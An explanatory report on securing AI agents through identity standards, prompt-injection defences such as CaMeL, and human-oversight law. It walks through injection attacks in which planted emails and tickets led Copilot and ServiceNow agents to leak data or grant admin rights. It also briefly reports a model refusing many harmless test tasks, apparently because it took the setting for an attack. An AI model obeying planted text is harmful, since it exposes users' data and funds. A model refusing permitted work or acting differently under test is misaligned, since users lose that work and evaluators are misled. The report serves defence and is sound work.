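**Short-lived tokens.** An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so a service will accept it from whoever presents it. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your calendar" screens, lets a company issue tokens that expire quickly, work with only one service and permit only certain actions. A one-year key stolen at a random moment stays valid for another six months on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token. Thefts of long-lived tokens have caused serious security incidents, so the shorter lifetime is a large improvement, although a program can still do a lot in five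 minutes.

An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, or DPoP, ties the token to a private key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

**The requesting user's rights.** When an employee asks an agent for something, the agent can act on the employee's behalf instead of on its own wide authority. In the strictest version it may do only what both of them are allowed to do:

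$$R_{\text{effective}} = R_{\text{user}} \cap R_{\text{agent}}$$

Here *R* is a set of permitted actions, and the symbol between the two sets means an action must belong to both. The insider who asked the patching agent to clear the firewall logs would fail, because the insider has no right to clear them. If the token also names both parties, the log can show that an agent acted for a particular employee, whereas with a borrowed password it would show only the employee.

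This is the most direct answer to the confused deputy problem, but also the hardest to apply everywhere, because sometimes an agent is useful for doing what the user cannot. An expenses agent, for example, has to write to the ledger, which employees who submit expenses should not be able to do. Similarly, Hardy's compiler had to write to a statistics file that customers were not supposed to change. In such cases the designer has to give the agent a narrow right of its own and make sure the agent uses it only for its intended purpose.

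Workflows that start from an event may have no requesting user. The supplier who emails an invoice, for example, has no account at the box company. The agent must then run on its own rights or those of the employee who built it, so security depends on how narrow those rights are.

Identity and access are even harder to manage when agents work in chains. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that existing methods can handle one party acting for another, but do not fully cover cases where agent A passes work to agent B, which calls agent C. Agent C may have no record of who made the original request or what that person was allowed to do.

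On this view, an agent's authorisation should be checked at every action. Many systems instead check permissions when a program starts and then reuse the result. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent. Because the agent still relies on the permissions it received at start-up, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a fresh check, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

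The remedy is a policy decision point, a central service that every request must pass through. It checks who is making the request, on whose behalf, for what action and on which record, then allows or denies it. An administrator can therefore stop an agent that is already running by withdrawing a permission. Requests can also be much more specific than a general right to make payments. An agent might request permission to pay one supplier $12,400 against one purchase order, and the service would refuse to let it pay anyone else.

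The drawback is that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policy still allows any payment under $50,000, the service will approve every wrong payment below that limit, as happened with the outdated procedure in the consulting-firm example.

### Where the standards stand

Most of the technical parts exist already. NIST's August post describes the main ones, and the table sorts them by how finished they are.

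| Standard or project | What it offers an agent | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | A cryptographic identity for a running program | Available |
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited, expiring access to a service | Available |
| DPoP | A token that works only with the holder's key | Available |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permission for one detailed action instead of a broad category | Available |
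| AuthZEN | A common way to ask a policy service for a decision | Available |
| WIMSE | Program identities that work across several systems | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | Authority that gets narrower as agents pass work along | In development |
| FIDO's work on agents | A credential tied to a consumer's own identity | Early |

The gaps are where agents differ most from older software, in long chains of delegation and in agents that act for members of the public. Even the available standards help only the companies that use them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that agents require detailed answers from an identity layer that "is still maturing in its use and deployment".

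Guidance on putting the parts together is less advanced. In January, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. The proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), consists largely of questions about what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to handle delegated authority, and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. The centre intends to produce a practice guide based on working examples that it would build in its laboratories from commercial products.

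The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference programme for Galluzzo's (2026) talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which still lists the project as "planned". In mid-November the NCCoE was offering a summary of the comments and inviting more on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the page's term for AI). It had yet to publish the draft project description. NIST has meanwhile published blog posts, including Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on 27 October.

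On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. Industry groups have also published advice, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

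The planned project will at first exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so the box company could use the eventual guide for its own invoice agent but not for a supplier's agent that writes to it. Governments are not ahead of companies in identifying agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the federal government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

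### An agent with exactly the right permissions

Suppose a company does all of this, so that its invoice agent has its own identity, a token that expires after ten minutes, and only the permissions it needs. The agent must still be able to pay suppliers, because that is its job. If it believes a false invoice and pays for boxes that never arrived, the payment comes from the right agent, with a valid permission and through the approved channel. A reader who commented on NIST's post objected that "permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

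Hardy's solution does not remove this problem. Capabilities worked for the compiler because its programmers knew which output belonged to whom and could write code that used the matching authority. An agent chooses which authority to use after reading instructions mixed with outside text, and prompt injection exploits that choice. The supplier has no capability to pay that it could give the agent, but the agent already has one, and invoices are supposed to influence how the agent uses it.

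Supporters of the access view concede part of this. Fisher and Galluzzo write that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit vulnerabilities, or use credentials that someone left behind to gain more access. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable", and what would limit the damage after a prompt injection. Besides limits on permissions, ASD's ACSC recommends overlapping layers of control, human approval for high-impact actions, and restricting agents to low-risk tasks for now.

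The best reply from supporters of this view is that people with the correct permissions can also be fooled, as when an accounts clerk falls for a false invoice. Companies have never found a way to make clerks impossible to fool, so they limit what one fooled clerk can do. One person adds a supplier, another approves the order and a third confirms delivery.

The same rules work for an agent. The payment service can refuse any payment that lacks an open purchase order and a goods receipt, or that goes to a bank account not already on file. If the agent cannot change any of those records, a persuasive invoice will not be enough to get money to a stranger. The agent might still pay a real supplier too early, but the company can usually get that money back. A daily limit puts a ceiling on what is left:

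$$\text{greatest loss before review} = \text{daily limit} \times \text{days between reviews}$$

With a limit of $50,000 a day and a review every five working days, at most $250,000 can be misdirected between reviews. The company can reduce that amount by lowering the limit or reviewing more often, even if the model remains just as easy to fool.

This reply is convincing for payments, because a simple program can check the payee, amount, order and delivery. It is much weaker for work that depends on judgement. When the box supplier charged $4.20, the agent was useful because it read further into the contract and found the fuel surcharge, which nobody had told it to look for. If a company lists every permitted step in advance, its agent cannot do this and works like the old software robot.

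Customer service is an even harder case. An agent that answers complaints needs to read a customer's record and write to that customer. A permission can limit it to that record and that address, but the policy service would still allow both a correct answer and a promise of a refund that the company does not owe.

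## The view that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data

An agent with only the permissions it needs can still follow instructions from the wrong person. Some security researchers believe that nobody can rule this out with current language models, and that companies should therefore design each workflow to stay safe even when someone fools the model.

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the reason. Willison, a programmer who coined the term prompt injection, explains that an application joins everything the model has to read into one sequence of tokens. For the invoice agent, that sequence might contain the accounts department's instructions, the contract and the supplier's invoice. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is:

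$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens so far, and the formula does not record who wrote each one. A developer can put markers around the invoice and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This helps, but the markers and the instruction are only more tokens, and the model may not act on them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published much the same view on 8 December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, and David C thinks there may never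 be a complete fix for prompt injection.

The NCSC post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could, at least in principle, have fixed its compiler by giving it a separate authority for each file, but David C thinks a company can only make a language model harder to fool and limit the harm when someone succeeds. If the company cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

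### Text that waits to be read

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described an attack by someone with no access to the system, who plants text for another person's model to read later. Researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. They named the attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications built with GPT-4. They also predicted that the danger would grow once models could act through other software with little oversight, as an invoice agent generally does.

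Willison lists 14 such flaws that researchers found in products from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave, but the models still tended to follow planted text.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability made public in June 2025, showed the problem in ordinary office software. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The security startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never clicked on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow instructions planted in the email. Its answer would then cause the employee's software to send confidential details to an outside server.

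Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how three safeguards failed. A filter for planted instructions missed the email because it read like normal business correspondence. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some types of link. The software could load content only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would pass requests on to other sites. Each safeguard worked only against the kinds of attack its designers had anticipated, and none restricted what Copilot could look up while a stranger's email was in its prompt.

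Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and took five months in all to fix the flaw. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is not evidence of theft, but it is good evidence that several layers of filters can fail together in a major product.

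Access controls would have helped only a little. Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read, so it would have passed a permission check at every step. The company could have reduced the possible loss by giving Copilot access to fewer files, but an assistant that cannot read its user's email is much less useful.

In August 2025, OpenAI fixed a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. An attack exploiting the flaw would also have been hard to notice, because the stolen data could leave from OpenAI's servers instead of the employee's computer, so the employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing.

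### How one ServiceNow agent drew in another

Aaron Costello of AppOmni, who also found BodySnatcher, showed in 2025 how planted text could pass from a weak agent to a strong one. He created an ordinary ServiceNow account that could open support tickets but not read other people's, and used it to plant instructions in a ticket. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. This agent could do little more than read and summarise, so it called on a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the planted one, where the ordinary user could read it.

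In further tests, the agents gave a user administrator rights and sent the contents of records outside the company, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Default settings caused this. ServiceNow automatically put agents that served the same chat channel into one team and made them visible to each other, and its standard models let agents look for help. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow agreed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, advises customers to require approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and to split agents into small teams so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call on one that edits records.

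This case exposes a gap in the rule that an agent may do only what both it and the requesting user are allowed to do. The requesting user was an administrator, who was allowed to do everything. The trouble came from the author of the ticket. The NCSC post recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the notation of the access view, this adds a third set:

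$$R_{\text{effective}} = R_{\text{user}} \cap R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{authors}}$$

The new set contains only the actions that everyone whose text is in the prompt is allowed to take. This rule would have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because the ordinary user had no right to read the confidential ticket. But it would also stop the invoice agent from paying an invoice it has read, because the supplier who wrote the invoice has no right to make payments from the box company's account. To follow the rule, the company has to separate reading the invoice from paying it.

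### Removing one of three properties

Willison's own, simpler advice is never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three.

He has little faith in products that advertise catching 95% of attacks. If each email had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker who sent 14 of them would succeed at least once about half the time:

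$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run on its own and requires human approval or some other reliable validation. Because Meta's third property includes changing state, the rule also covers fraudulent payments, which can happen without private data leaving the company.

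The invoice agent has all three properties. The company could accept invoices only from senders it has checked, although this fails if somebody takes over a real supplier's mailbox. It could cut off the agent's access to contracts and payments, so that the agent only sorts incoming mail. Or it could let the agent prepare each payment and have a person release it. Only the last option keeps most of the agent's usefulness, but the company would lose the unattended payments it probably wanted.

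Meta acknowledges that some background processes fit the rule badly because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes and can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Six ways to build the separation

A company that wants more automation has to change how the agent works internally. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so their six patterns restrict an agent to particular kinds of task.

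| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a malicious request can still pick an allowed action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside material | Change what goes into an action, such as the body of an email |
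| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a limited answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about that one document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Distort the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Distort the values that the program handles |
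| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the step before the removal |

In one of their examples, an agent looks for this month's invoices among a company's files and emails them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent might obey a file that told it to send something else. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who plants a malicious file can at most get that file emailed to the accounts department, which they could also have done by writing a normal invoice.

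These patterns make agents less flexible. A database agent built this way cannot look at the result of one query and decide that it needs another. The patterns also protect some things better than others. If an assistant plans in advance to reply to an email, planted text cannot make it delete the inbox, but it may still influence the reply's content.

### The box invoice in CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") in 2025. It follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds a check on where data may go. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it fixes a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. In that pattern, the planning model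 never reads the notes, so it correctly plans to look up Bob's address and send the document. But if somebody has tampered with the notes, the model that reads them may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there.

CaMeL deals with this by labelling every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the plan, carries the labels along and checks the company's rules before each tool call. The invoice would go through these steps:

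1. The accounts department writes a standing request to compare each invoice with the contract and pay it if the price is right. CaMeL trusts this request.
2. The planning model turns the request into a short program without seeing any invoice.
3. The interpreter fetches the supplier's invoice and labels its text untrusted.
4. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the supplier number, the bank account, the quantity of 3,100, the price of $4.00 and the total of $12,400. All five values keep the untrusted label.
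5. The program looks up the contract and finds that the price matches.
6. Before paying, the interpreter checks the rule for payments.

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of such a rule. A payment may go ahead only if neither its recipient nor its amount comes from untrusted data:

$$\text{pay} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient untrusted} \lor \text{amount untrusted})$$

If the invoice contains planted text that names a different bank account, the text cannot change the plan, because the planning model never reads it. It may cause the reading model to return the attacker's account number, but that number is labeled untrusted, so the interpreter blocks the payment.

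The same rule would block an honest invoice if the program copied the account and total from it. To avoid this, the company could have the program take the account from the company's supplier file and calculate the total by multiplying the contract price by the quantity on the warehouse's goods receipt. The rule might still block the payment, because the program used a number from the invoice to find the supplier's record, and in the tracking that Nikolaou and colleagues use, a value is only as trustworthy as the least trusted thing it depends on. The company would probably need an exception for accounts already on file with an open order. CaMeL's designers list the work of writing and maintaining such rules as one of its main limitations.

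When the price is $4.20, the program can use a model to check whether the contract allows a fuel surcharge, but only if the planning model included that step before receiving the price. Otherwise the program stops.

The wording of the request matters too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL's threat model excludes payments directed by a document. An employee who asks an agent to pay whatever a bill specifies hands the decision to whoever wrote the bill. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies CaMeL's trust in the initial request as a weakness, since the whole plan depends on that request. If an employee pasted part of a supplier's email into the request, for example, the planning model would read the supplier's words as the employee's.

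CaMeL's rules matter as much as its separation between models. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with rule checking off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With rule checking on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

### What the protection costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. If invoice processing had the same 13.4-point drop, about 13 more invoices in every hundred would need a clerk.

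In other tests, CaMeL was also very secure but reduced the number of tasks completed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a more extreme result on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The figure of 29 may be too low, because the paper presents a competing system, which completed 59, and its researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison.

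Part of the performance loss arises because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs to know the format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description. The loss is smaller with stronger models, which suggests that it will shrink as models improve at planning.

They also found that protecting each agent separately does not protect a team. In their demonstration, one agent read job applications from a database, an orchestrator summarised them, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL. Text planted in the database could not change the first two agents' plans. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

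The paying agent in the box company would have the same weakness if it accepted another agent's message that an invoice was valid. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on something a tool returned. Across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with two channels. In the test of professional tasks, the second channel lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

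### Are models becoming resistant?

This engineering would be unnecessary if models learned to ignore planted text, and the best ones have improved a great deal. Peters-Gill and colleagues made 949 attack attempts on each model without CaMeL. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They also succeeded just 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions either.

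The most striking result comes from a test in July 2026 that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers placed planted text in 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times against AI coding tools. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results:

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
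|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with an automated check on actions | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models without that check, on average | 0.09% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The second row matters most for this objection because it suggests that nearly all of the resistance came from the Claude models themselves. The gap between Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain. Anthropic paid for the test and published it when promoting the check, although Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic the scenarios. The testers also used their own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

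The true success rate can be above zero even when no attempt succeeds. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/*n*, which is 0.4% for 720 attempts. But these attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not really independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%.

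Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The testers developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not tune them to any of the models in the table. Ma and colleagues found that a defence often looks much stronger against a fixed set of attacks than it is against an attacker who adapts to it.

Models may also behave differently in a familiar test. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted tests from AgentDojo, and Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in them. The researchers suspect that it associated the setting with attacks. If so, it might be less cautious with real invoices.

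Even a very low attack success rate leaves some risk for a company with a public inbox, because planted emails cost almost nothing to send. At 0.09% per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Supporters of this view therefore want to limit the damage from a successful attack, because a low success rate does not limit it.

However, CaMeL leaves some of a company's work unfinished every day. In the October tests, it prevented no attacks on GPT-5.5 because none had succeeded without it. With models this resistant, full CaMeL is hard to justify for an agent that only drafts or sorts. Protection is easier to justify for an agent that can move money, and the company can get much of CaMeL's benefit with little lost work by taking bank account details only from its own records and never passing a supplier's words to the payment agent as instructions.

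None of these defences is meant to catch a false invoice that contains no instructions. To catch one, the company still has to check invoices against orders and deliveries.

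## The view that a person must answer for consequential decisions

Suppose the box company also uses an agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. The agent can access only the files it needs, and nobody has planted instructions in them. It rejects a good candidate because of a six-year gap in employment, which the candidate spent caring for a parent. Neither tighter permissions nor CaMeL would have helped, because no one misused the agent.

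Many regulators, judges and campaigners for workers' rights believe that a job candidate rejected by an AI agent is owed a person who understands the decision, can change it and will answer for it. A recruiter who doesn't understand the rejection can't tell whether it was a mistake, and one who can't overrule the agent can't correct it. If nobody has to answer for the rejection, the company has little reason to find out how often the agent makes such mistakes.

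This argument doesn't depend on agents making more mistakes than people. A court can question a recruiter under oath, and an employer can retrain or dismiss them. An agent can give reasons on request, but they may not be the real ones. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

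### Five ways to involve a person

Companies can ask for a person's approval at several points in a workflow, or bring a person in only afterwards.

| Form | At the box company | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A clerk allows every payment | A contract price that somebody altered earlier |
| Approval of a plan | A manager agrees that the agent will match invoices and then pay | Wrong details that the agent fills in later |
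| Approval above a threshold | A supervisor allows payments over $20,000 | The $12,400 invoice, or a large bill split in two |
| Review of samples | An accountant checks some payments every Friday | Most individual errors |
| Appeal afterwards | A supplier asks a person to reconsider a refused invoice | Errors that nobody notices or that favour the supplier |

The threshold for human approval can also depend on the kind of action or how unusual it is. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments and messages, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that allows an action, denies it or refers it to a person. It refers any action that its rules don't cover. A company can also have it refer high-impact actions even when all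 the paperwork is complete, so that somebody takes responsibility for them.

How well approval works depends on what the reviewer sees. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer and financial records, collects competitors' prices from the web and emails a report outside the company. The email may break company policy only because of what the agent read earlier, so a reviewer who sees just the email might approve it. An attacker could also lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions. Kaptein and colleagues still value approval, because a person who sees the whole sequence can use judgement that no fixed rule can match. They want software to decide when to ask for approval and what to show the reviewer.

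The stage at which a person gives approval also matters. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, has recruiters approve the shortlist and the final choice, and trains them to expect that its agents may misread unusual careers. But a recruiter who studies only the top of a ranked list may approve the shortlist without ever opening the file of a candidate with a six-year career gap.

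### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, providers (the companies that develop these systems or have them developed) must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely.

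The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to "deployers", the organisations that use the systems. It requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use.

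Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Its one strict rule is that two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for police and border authorities. A company that uses an AI agent for recruitment could therefore argue that checking a sample of rejections is enough.

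The rule on automation bias may also be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn recruiters not to trust the scores, but the employer decides how much time they get to review each file.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the new dates:

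- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices

As of December 2026, neither article binds any company. Systems in use before the new dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could start using a recruitment agent in November 2027 and claim the exemption. But companies often replace the model inside an agent, and the Act does not make clear whether that counts as a significant change.

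The invoice agent will stay outside these rules even after 2027, however much it pays out, because Annex III does not list paying suppliers. An agent that refuses refunds would normally be outside them too. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive and does not include an agent that assesses only companies' creditworthiness. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk class. A provider may be able to take it out by showing that it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

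General assistants are harder to classify. The draft would treat an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* concludes that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking on regulation as preliminary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports a warning from the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions. This seems a minor concern for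 business agents, because the definition includes systems whose decisions can influence "physical or virtual environments", as making a payment does.

### Data protection law in the EU and Britain

An older European law already gives the rejected candidate some protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

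Courts have made it harder for a company to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" each time. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud, which was backed by the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the closures, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

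In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A company whose recruitment agent scores applicants could therefore fall under Article 22 if an employer buys those scores and rejects everyone below a cutoff.

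Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover decisions about companies, decisions with minor effects, or decisions that a person really makes after considering an agent's advice, so most supplier payments are outside it. But a self-employed supplier is a person under the GDPR and might have a claim if an agent's refusal to pay had serious effects.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. A British company can now usually let an agent reject a job applicant by itself, but the company must tell the applicant about the decision and allow them to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

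According to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the strict limits remain for significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data. Such data includes information about health, religion and ethnic origin. If the candidate's own illness caused the six-year gap and the agent took it into account, these limits could apply.

Like Article 22, the new rules do not cover decisions about companies, decisions without significant effects, or decisions with meaningful human involvement. Guidance from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, will partly determine what counts as meaningful. The regulator opened a consultation on the guidance on 31 March 2026.

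The British approach relies mostly on appeals. It costs companies less than approval beforehand, but it puts more of the work on the applicant, who has to realise that the decision may be wrong and then ask a person to review it.

### California and Singapore

California's privacy agency finalised rules on automated decision-making in September 2025. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and financial services. A business must notify people before using the technology on them and explain its use on request. It must also let them opt out, with some exceptions, such as when they can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision.

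The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers it and other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This requirement is close to what supporters of this view want, and demands much more than having an employee click "approve".

California's rules do not cover supplier payments, businesses too small for the state's privacy law, or public bodies. A state benefits office could therefore use an agent without following the rules.

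Singapore's framework, unlike European and Californian law, is voluntary and has wide coverage. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework, first published on 22 January 2026, as a best-practice guide. It is aimed at any organisation that uses agents built on generative AI, so it covers the invoice agent that those laws leave out. The framework also acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

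### When several agents share a decision

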